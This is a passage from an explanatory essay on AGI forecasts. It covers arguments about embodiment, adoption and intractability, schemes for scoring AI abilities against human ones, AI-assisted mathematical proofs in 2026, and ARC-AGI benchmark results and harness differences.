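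Moravec did not draw a sceptical conclusion from it either. In 1998 he estimated that matching the work of the human retina takes about a billion computer instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take about 10^14 instructions a second. He expected computers of that power to be cheap in the 2020s and robots to reach human-level intelligence by about 2040. A single high-end AI chip now exceeds his figure, but robots have not kept pace, which suggests that they need more than computing power or that his figure was too low.

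How much delay this implies depends on the definition of AGI. Minsky's machine had to be able to grease a car, so meeting his definition would have to wait for robotics. Hassabis and Legg define AGI by cognitive abilities, and a system could meet their definitions without hands if thinking can be separated from the body. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that it can. Her paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) describes four mistakes that lead researchers to expect AGI too soon. One is assuming that intelligence is all in the brain. She argued that people understand even abstract matters through their bodies, as when they speak of a warm welcome or a heavy loss, and that their feelings and social habits shape what they notice and care about. Another is treating success at a narrow task as a first step toward general intelligence, which is like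 climbing a tree and reporting progress toward the Moon.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, makes a related argument that a system can't learn what language means from text alone. In 2020 she and Alexander Koller imagined two people on separate desert islands who exchange messages by underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and begins to answer in place of one of them. It manages small talk. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so it can't give useful advice. Bender and Koller also cited a 2003 experiment in which nine-month-old American babies who played with Mandarin speakers learned to tell certain Mandarin sounds apart, while babies who watched the same speakers on television did not.

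Guerzhoy separates two claims in this argument. The first is that a system trained only on text will not learn how the world works, and so will give bad answers. GPT-2 gave useless replies when Bender and Koller tried the bear question on it, but later models give sensible ones. Models also learned fluent language without interacting with people, though they needed vastly more language than a baby hears. The second claim is that training on text alone cannot, in principle, teach a system meaning, however good its answers are. No test of behaviour could refute that claim, so it gives no reason to expect any particular ability to arrive late.

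Mitchell's argument is more likely to matter for the date of AGI, because it implies that disembodied systems will lack common sense in ordinary thinking too. The evidence so far is mixed. One well-known test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, used sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and asked what was too big. Its designers thought a machine would need common sense to pass. Language models had passed by 2022. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, which Marcus co-wrote, reported this result and concluded that the test had been weaker than its designers hoped. That may be true, but critics who say so after each test need to name one whose result would change their minds.

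### From invention to use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, focus less on what models can do than on how they come into use. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate three processes that people often confuse: inventing better methods, building applications with them, and adopting those applications. They argue that the first can move quickly while the other two take decades. For example, factory owners at first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came about forty years later, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

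One of their examples is a tool that the medical software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests, but when researchers checked it in a hospital, it missed two-thirds of the cases and raised many false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is a good sign of sepsis in old records but useless as a warning. Hospitals can find such faults only by trying a system on real patients, and safety concerns limit how fast they can do that.

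One objection is that AI spreads faster than electric motors did because people already own computers. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that counting users is misleading. In an August 2024 survey, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of their working hours. A stronger objection is that the gap between method and application might close. Firms already know how to take on new employees, and a system that learned the job as an employee does would need no special application or rebuilt factory. The disagreement therefore again depends on continual learning, because without it each firm has to adapt the system to its own work.

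Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. In November 2025 they published a joint statement with members of the AI Futures Project, who expect much faster change. The two groups agreed that AGI in a strong sense would not be a normal technology if it came soon, and that it might not come this decade. They also agreed that AI systems would soon saturate most existing benchmarks but might still fail at everyday tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor forecast slow economic change. The calm bond markets are consistent with that forecast, but they are weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AGI itself would arrive later under OpenAI's economic definition, while under Hassabis's definition only its consequences would be delayed.

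Ege Erdil agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the next few years but, unlike them, thinks full automation would make the economy grow explosively. He was a researcher at Epoch AI when he published *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* in April 2025, and he told Patel that month that he expected AI to be able to replace remote workers around 2045. He expects this to take decades because he thinks models still lack several abilities, such as acting coherently over long periods, and that each will require much more computing power.

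The computing power that goes into the largest training runs has grown about a billionfold since AlexNet in 2012. In that time AI gained perhaps three broad new abilities: playing hard games, using language and reasoning at length. That is roughly a thousandfold increase for each. Suppose the largest runs grow fourfold a year from 2025 until 2030, when 80,000 Hours expects shortages to bite, and then only double each year. The first thousandfold increase takes five years and the second takes ten:

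| Broad abilities still missing | Year when computing power suffices |
|---|---|
| One | 2030 |
| Two | 2040 |
| Three | 2050 |

These figures are illustrative, not Erdil's, but they show how someone can accept the trends behind the short forecasts and still expect AGI around the middle of the century. If algorithms have improved threefold a year and continue to do so, the third ability arrives earlier, in the early 2040s. The weakest part of the argument is the number of missing abilities, because nobody knows how many there are, and what one person counts as three abilities another may count as one.

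Events since then have gone partly against Erdil. Agents improved noticeably by early 2026, after companies trained them on practical tasks. This suggests that at least some of what he thought was missing depended more on better training than on a thousandfold increase in computing power. He is in a good position to judge, because in 2025 he co-founded Mechanize, a company that builds such training tasks. His financial interests don't explain why he published a date decades away, since his income now depends on automating office work.

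### Van Rooij's theorem

Cognitive scientists and computer scientists including van Rooij and Guest claim to have proved that building human-like intelligence by learning from data is intractable (*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, 2024). This means that the time and data needed grow so fast with the size of the problem that they soon become astronomical. From this, they conclude that any system engineers build in the next few decades is extremely unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even a single coherent capacity of one, such as language or perception.

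They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, and give her every advantage. Her data are perfect, with no errors or bias. She may use any method of machine learning, including those nobody has invented yet. They also grant that the mind is a computation, so a program that behaves as people do certainly exists. She draws pairs from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation s and something that a person might do in it, b. From these she has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that meets the following condition:

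Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the set that people might show in situation s, so |B_s| / |B| is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. If there are ten possible behaviours and people might show two of them, that chance is 20%. The program has to beat chance by a margin of ε(n), where n is the length of the situation's description. This margin may shrink as situations grow more complex, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed number d. In the example above, if n is 100 and d is 2, a success rate of 20.01% would be enough. She doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as her chance of finding one is non-negligible in the same sense.

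The proof works by contradiction and uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies strings of n bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and promises that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to tell which case holds, and Shuichi Hirahara, a computer scientist, showed in 2022 that it is intractable. Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could run it on the labelled strings and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat chance, the first case would hold, and otherwise the second. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which would contradict Hirahara's result, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that she can have no such method.

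Guerzhoy (2024) objects in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the letter D stands for two different things. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the story about Dr. Ingenia, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including ones that look nothing like human behaviour. The proof therefore shows that no method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists have known in broad terms since the 1980s. It doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the hard ones to learn. Human chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess, which alone rules out most of the possibilities.

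His simplest demonstration replaces "human behaviour" in the proof with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", the collection on which AlexNet won its contest. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to label those photographs is intractable, yet networks have been doing it since 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. AlexNet succeeded because its design had a built-in leaning that suited pictures, which computer scientists call an inductive bias. A proof ruling out AGI would have to show that no inductive bias suits human behaviour.

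Guerzhoy also considers a possible repair to the proof. People can follow arbitrary procedures with pen and paper, so perhaps some of their behaviour is as hard to learn as a secret code. He replies that if the training data include the intermediate steps, learning may become much easier, and if they don't, the task may no longer be interesting. No observer, human or machine, could learn to predict messages that a person has encrypted with a secret random key, for instance. He claims only that the theorem leaves open whether AGI is achievable.

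Language models are a further reason for doubt. A model that picked the next fragment at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would be right 0.002% of the time if only one fragment fitted, and real models do thousands of times better on text they have never seen. Writing is a large part of human behaviour, and ordinary training easily meets Dr. Ingenia's standard for it. van Rooij and colleagues could answer that the models will fail as situations become more complex, since intractability concerns how fast the required computation grows. But a result about growth doesn't establish the size at which the computation becomes infeasible, so it can't support "the next few decades" or any other period.

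They predicted that the apparent human-likeness of 2025 and 2026 systems would disappear under rigorous testing. Many impressive results have turned out weaker when other researchers examined them closely. But they also write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is not testing it critically enough, which means no result could count against their view. Their later article, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, repeats the theorem and adds that the sun will die before anyone creates AGI through machine learning.

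The existence of people is a problem for any claim this strong. Guerzhoy observes that physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable for any physical process, then either P = NP (roughly, every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve), which most computer scientists believe is false, or something exponentially unlikely happened here. The theorem concerns Dr. Ingenia's narrower task of copying samples of human behaviour, which is not how evolution worked, so a repaired version could survive this objection. Evolution also had a whole planet and hundreds of millions of years, so its success does not guarantee that engineers will do the same by 2030 or by 2060.

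## How present systems score across the range of human abilities

Optimists and sceptics disagree about how many human abilities present systems still lack. A system that is mediocre at everything may need only more scaling, while one that is excellent in some fields and very poor in others may need a new idea. One way to find out is to give machines the kinds of test that psychologists have developed over more than a century to measure a wide range of human abilities.

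### Ten domains and two models

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 across the range of human abilities in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are as broad and as good as a well-educated adult's, excluding physical skills. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. His co-authors include Marcus and the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the theory of human abilities that the paper uses.

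That theory, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, rests on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores rise and fall together. If people who can repeat a list of digits backwards also tend to be good at mental arithmetic, psychologists infer that both tests draw on one broader ability, working memory. Most major intelligence tests now follow the theory at least loosely. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten domains from it, adapted human tests for each, and counted each for 10% of the total score.

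| Domain (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
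| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil; avoid making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out the rotated copy of a shape | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Read, copy and react quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, although most people would find the memory tasks much easier. One memory task is to describe the main conflict in a film seen the previous weekend.

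The total rose by 30 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and ten of those points came from vision and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked. GPT-5 is still missing 43 points, and 23 of them are in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, where it did no better than GPT-4. Progress in the other seven domains can't continue for long, because only 20 points are left there. OpenAI released the models 29 months apart, and a straight line through the two totals reaches 100% in early 2029, which is a poor forecast for these reasons.

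Hendrycks and colleagues scored no model later than GPT-5, so their figures describe the state of AI in 2025.

The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues describes tasks and gives examples rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can mark a system against it using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for companies to train for the test, but two graders can disagree. The marks come in whole points, so a zero can mean "very poor" as well as "none at all". Hendrycks and colleagues also say that other weights would be reasonable, and that a score of 100% means mastery of all ten domains, which is more than a university degree guarantees.

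### Whether to average

They warn, too, that the total could mislead. A system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, makes this his main objection. Fares Fourati, a researcher at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, argues that an ordinary average lets a system make up for a complete failure in one domain with excellence in another. He replaces it with a family of averages called the generalised mean:

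M(p) = ((1/n) Σ s^p)^(1/p)

Here s is the score in each domain, n is the number of domains, and Σ means the sum over all domains. The number p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. When p is −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

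Suppose a system scores 60% in nine domains and zero in the tenth. The arithmetic mean is 540 / 10, or 54%. The geometric mean is zero, because multiplying by zero wipes out everything else. Small improvements in the tenth domain then have very different effects:

| Score in the tenth domain | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 54.1% | 39.8% | 8.7% |
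| 10% | 55% | 50.2% | 40% |

A one-point gain in the missing ability hardly changes the arithmetic mean but raises the geometric mean by 40 points. That jump happens at the bottom of the scale, where a grader has the most trouble telling "very poor" from "none".

Fourati replaces each zero score with one millionth of full marks, so that a single zero doesn't reduce the whole geometric mean to zero. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, although the true value is zero. A replacement a million times smaller would have given about 4%. His preferred measure averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, and gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. (He puts GPT-5's arithmetic mean at 58%, one point above the published total.) He notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, but the two percentages measure different things, so it is hard to see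 why they should match.

The strict averages, like the odds of assembling AGI from parts, also depend on how finely someone divides the abilities. GPT-5 got full marks for recognising speech, two-thirds of the marks for its own voice, and none for rhymes, rhythm or musical judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues' weights make that 60% for hearing. Fourati calculates that a geometric mean of the same five parts is close to zero, which understates the hearing of a system that recognises speech so well.

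Fourati supports his stricter measure with evidence that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others, and that extreme imbalance between abilities usually goes with serious difficulties in daily life. Machines don't follow this pattern. GPT-4 scored zero in four of the ten domains, yet millions of people found it useful.

The right average for a forecast depends on the kind of work being forecast. Translating a contract takes language and knowledge, and a translator with no memory of last week can still do it well. Running an office for a year takes nearly every ability on the list, so lacking one can make the others much less useful. Hassabis's definition, which requires every human cognitive ability, amounts to looking only at the lowest score. By that standard, GPT-5 made no progress over GPT-4, because both scored zero for memory storage.

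### Comparing machines with samples of people

Google DeepMind published a different scheme in March 2026. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, complain that earlier schemes leave out parts of human thinking and lack solid comparisons with people. Legg is one of the co-authors. They list ten faculties:

- **Perception:** taking in information through the senses.
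- **Generation:** producing speech, text, movements or computer commands.
- **Attention:** focusing on what matters.
- **Learning:** gaining knowledge and skills from experience or teaching.
- **Memory:** storing and retrieving information, including general knowledge.
- **Reasoning:** drawing valid conclusions.
- **Metacognition:** monitoring and controlling one's own thinking, for instance by noticing that one doesn't know the answer.
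- **Executive functions:** planning, holding back a hasty response and switching to another approach.
- **Problem solving:** combining the other faculties to find solutions in a particular field.
- **Social cognition:** interpreting other people and responding suitably.

Speed is not on the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, though Burnell and colleagues would still measure it separately.

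Their procedure has three steps. Researchers first test a system on many tasks for each faculty, using questions that its developers have never seen and that an outside body has audited. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of people the system beats in each faculty and plot the ten percentages side by side. Because they don't combine these into an overall average, they don't have to decide whether good reasoning makes up for bad memory.

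Burnell and colleagues think that a system below the human median in even one faculty would probably struggle with some real situations, while one above the median in all ten would probably do well in many. Most people would fail this second standard. If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. People who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others, which raises the share. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed bell curves, one person in eleven would pass. A system could therefore do what people typically can, as Legg's minimal AGI requires, and still fall below the median in at least one faculty.

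Burnell and colleagues published three hypothetical profiles but no results for any real system. They say researchers still lack good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Their scheme is the more careful of the two, but so far only the one by Hendrycks and colleagues has produced scores.

### Whether tools can fill a gap

The two groups also disagree about what to test. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strong ability to cover for a weak one. One example is giving a model the same documents every time it starts work because it can't remember them from the day before. They object that this is slow and expensive, and that it fails when a job builds on weeks of experience. Another example is attaching a search engine to a model that makes up facts. The search engine can find a date in a database, but it doesn't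 give the model a memory of its own past work.

Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools. Companies often don't reveal how the parts of their products fit together, and the parts may be impossible to separate. Testing the model alone also wouldn't measure what people use. Burnell and colleagues concede that their approach makes a model's measured intelligence depend on the software and tools around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

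Tools might help with some of the memory tests that GPT-5 failed. An assistant that kept notes and searched them could recall an address, a grocery list or the ending of yesterday's draft of a novel. Notes would help less with a test that requires the system to apply a user's preferences over time without a reminder, because it may not check them. In vision, a simple program can rotate a shape perfectly, but only if the model first describes the shape correctly, and GPT-5 got just half the marks for perception. Tools don't improve speed, since every look-up takes time.

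A forecast of what machines will be able to do should use scores for whole systems, meaning models with their tools, because an employer who wants a client's address has no reason to care whether the assistant remembered it or searched for it. But estimating how long a job an agent can handle also requires scores for the model without its tools. An agent that relies on rereading its notes may do well for a day and fail after a month, when there are too many notes, and a short test of the whole system would not reveal this.

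### The autumn of 2026 in mathematics

GPT-5 already scores 10 out of 10 for mathematics, because the scale stops at the level of a well-educated adult. A model that proved a famous conjecture couldn't score any higher. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 show how far above that level AI systems can rise in one field, which a test of breadth can't measure.

On 8 September, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time according to the equations of fluid flow. (A real fluid can't, so the equations would no longer describe it well.) OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) argues that it can. In its example, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, spinning ever faster as it shrinks, while its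 total energy stays finite. The official statement of the problem allows an outside force in a solution of this kind.

A group of about 10,000 agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and found the proof 88 hours after the effort began. OpenAI's researchers directed the search, giving different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. They also used another AI tool to pass useful ideas between groups.

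On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published a 79-page paper in which a fluid reaches infinite speed with no outside force, a stronger result than OpenAI's. Alpöge also released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis that day. Riemann studied a function whose zeros, the points where it equals zero, carry information about how often prime numbers occur. He conjectured that, apart from some well-understood cases, all the zeros lie on a single line.

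According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work toward a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps and, he wrote, "far outpaced me". He admitted that he was not yet an expert on those parts of the argument and that his summary of them might make no sense.

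The problem may also have been within human reach. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it with colleagues months earlier. Mathematicians are still checking that draft. Even so, few people expected an AI-assisted proof so soon. The well-known mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that one might come in 2050.

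### What outsiders have verified

Lean, the language of Alpöge's proof, uses a small program called the kernel to check each step. That leaves two possible errors, a bug in the kernel or code that proves a different statement from the one mathematicians care about.

Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 21 November, outside experts from the groups that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of standard mathematics, certified that both the statement of the Riemann hypothesis and its proof were correct. They used several checkers written in different programming languages, since the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. Two of the checkers have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. The experts also worked from an inert copy in case the original files contained malicious code.

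unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that the statement Alpöge proved is identical to the definition already in Mathlib, so he had not swapped in an easier problem. Sutherland's checks covered all 175,187 modules of the proof and found that its main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. That rules out an extra assumption hidden somewhere in 17 million lines.

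The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for solving the Riemann hypothesis, still listed it as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in an approved outlet, at least two years of scrutiny after that, and general acceptance by mathematicians, so it could not have paid the prize before late 2028 even if nobody doubted the solution.

The evidence for the two Navier–Stokes results is weaker. Astra translated OpenAI's proof into Lean and verified it in 17 hours. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) said this check gave mathematicians confidence but the result still faced further scrutiny. TVP World's *openai claims ai solved a millennium prize math problem* reported no independent verdict at the time. Understanding AI described the problem as solved by November. The Hindustan Times reported soon after the release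 of Alpöge and Buckmaster's paper that the proof depended on a numerical certificate they had not yet published. Outsiders cannot check the whole argument until they publish it.

### Why fields with checkable answers come first

A reliable checker supplies the rewards for training reasoning models and also lets developers turn a small chance of success into a large one. Suppose a model has one chance in a thousand of solving a problem, and developers run 10,000 independent attempts. They can expect about ten correct solutions, with a chance above 99.99% of getting at least one, and the checker picks out the correct ones. Without it, they have 10,000 answers, nearly all wrong, and no good way to choose among them, and paying for more attempts mostly adds wrong answers.

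Plentiful data is a rival explanation for the high scores. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute high scores in knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics to the vast amount of training text on these subjects. That could explain GPT-5's essays, which no program can mark reliably. It can't fully explain the Riemann hypothesis case, because no published text contained a proof to copy. Data seems to bring models up to the level of existing writing, and checkers let them go further.

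Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest math problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. A couple can't hold 10,000 weddings to find the best plan, and no program can predict whether two guests will quarrel if they share a table.

Most jobs have some parts that a program can check. Software can confirm that every case cited in a legal brief exists and that every quotation is accurate, but not that the argument will persuade the judge. Developers can therefore train models to stop inventing cases long before they can train them to choose winning arguments.

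## Whether present systems can learn what they were not trained on

Reliable checkers let developers train a model to a very high standard in fields they have picked in advance, but a new employee also has to cope with problems nobody prepared her for. Chollet made this distinction in 2019, when he argued that developers can produce skill by supplying practice data. One of his examples was OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. It had practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years, with only a fraction of the game's characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, some players who were not champions found ways to beat it.

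Chollet's measure of intelligence divides what a system achieves by what it needed to get there. In simplified form, it is an average over many tasks of

GD / (P + E)

Generalization difficulty (GD) is the share of the solution that the practice material doesn't reveal. P is how much of the solution the system contained before it started, and E is how much relevant information it took in while learning. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a GD of 0.6. The first had little built-in knowledge (P = 0.1) and needed little practice (E = 0.2), so it scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2), or 2. The second had a P of 0.5 and an E of 0.7, so it scores 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.7), or 0.5.

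Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defines them by the length of the shortest program, as Legg and Hutter defined complexity. He therefore designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, as a practical substitute. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry, which keeps P small, and each comes with a few examples, which keeps E small. Each puzzle also has its own rule, so practising on others should help little.

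### One puzzle, step by step

A solver sees pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 cells by 30. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is a small invented example, with letters for red, green and blue:

```
Example 1                  Example 2                  Test
R R . . .     R R . . .    R R . . .     . . . . .    . . . R .
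R R . G .  →  R R . . .    . . . . .  →  . . . . .    B . . R .  →  ?
. . . . .     . . . . .    . . G G G     . . G G G    B B . . .
B . . . .     . . . . .    B . . . .     . . . . .    B . . . .
```

After the first example, the rule might be to keep the red shape, keep the square, or keep whatever is in the top left corner. The second example rules out all three, because the red shape in the corner disappears and a green line stays. Keeping the largest shape fits both examples, so the answer is the blue shape alone. A language model receives the same grids as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour.

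ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles combine several rules. A puzzle might require the solver to keep the largest shape, paint it the colour of the smallest one, and turn it once for every shape that was removed. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first set and about 300 seconds to solve one from the second. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which runs the tests and competitions.

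### How ARC-AGI-2 fell

The winning program in the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did badly for years, even as they grew larger. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* called this "novel task adaptation ability never seen before" in GPT models, though OpenAI had trained the preview on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

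The released version of o3 scored only 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. ARC Prize's *Results* shows that GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5% by July 2026. Either models had become much better at working out new rules, or developers had given them so much practice that few of the rules were new to them.

Good evidence supports part of the second explanation. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt contained only digits and did not mention ARC or any colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC puzzles use for those digits. The foundation concluded that the training data probably contained plenty of ARC material. A developer can also generate practice puzzles automatically, by having a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then training it on the successful reasoning. After millions of these, a hidden puzzle may closely resemble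 one the model was trained on.

Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) shows how far specialised training can raise a benchmark score. The IT services company trained a 75-million-parameter network only on ARC data. After about four hours on one chip, it solved roughly 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, by Cognizant's own count. The network cannot write a sentence, and it scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, so its skill did not carry over well even to harder puzzles in the same format.

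### Games without instructions

The foundation responded to these problems with a new format, ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026. It consists of small video games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has up to five keys and can also undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. A person might press a key, see a small square move, and find that it stops at a grey bar. If the square then touches a yellow cell and the bar opens, the person has learned something that will probably matter in the next level. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine rules introduced in the earlier ones.

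Of the 135 games, 110 are private and deliberately unlike the public ones. The designers ran random play for up to a million steps to make sure luck would almost never get a player through a level after the first. They had ten members of the public try each game and kept it only if at least two finished every level. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

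A solver's score depends on how many actions it needs. For each level it completes, the basic formula is

S = (h / a)²

Here h is the number of actions a typical successful human player took the first time they played the level, and a is the number the machine took. If the human took 10 actions and the machine takes 20, the machine scores 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. A machine can earn a small bonus on a level by taking fewer actions than the human, but no game score can exceed 100%.

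Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last, for a total of 15. Suppose a person needs 10 actions for each level, and a machine completes the first three in 10, 20 and 40 actions before it gets stuck. Its level scores are 100%, 25% and 6.25%, and its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15, or about 11%. A machine with a very low score may therefore still have completed some levels.

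The formula is a reasonable proxy for E, the experience term in Chollet's measure, but it leaves out computation. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), which argues that perception limits models more than planning does, notes that thinking does not count against the score. A machine may reason for hours before it makes a move. In September, GPT-6 Astra's best run on the standard setup cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

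| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5% |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 95.0% | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's settings | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% |
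| 10 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 100% |

ARC Prize doesn't name the harness used for the three November scores. Its list reports GPT-6's score under OpenAI's settings, so the November scores may come from similar setups. They therefore don't establish a rise from 62.7% to 100% in ten weeks.

A model that does well on the static puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 may still do badly on the games in ARC-AGI-3. In November, Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the puzzles and 2.55% on the games. In October, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.8%. In the games, a solver has to find information that the puzzles provide at the start.

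### Why one model got 62.7% and 99.9%

The two scores for Astra come from different harnesses. With the standard harness, the model chooses an action and what to record in its notes. The harness passes those notes to the next turn and discards the rest of the reasoning. OpenAI's settings, which ARC Prize runs through its "Provider Adapter", keep the hidden reasoning between turns. They also use compaction, which replaces old parts of a long record with a summary when space runs short.

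OpenAI had raised the issue in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. With the two settings enabled, Sol solved all six levels. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a fair comparison needs one setup for everyone, without any company's special features.

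The memory settings affected scores more than the amount of reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with reasoning switched off, Astra still scored 96.7% on OpenAI's settings, 34 points above its best result on the standard harness. On the standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%), possibly because a model without hidden reasoning works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

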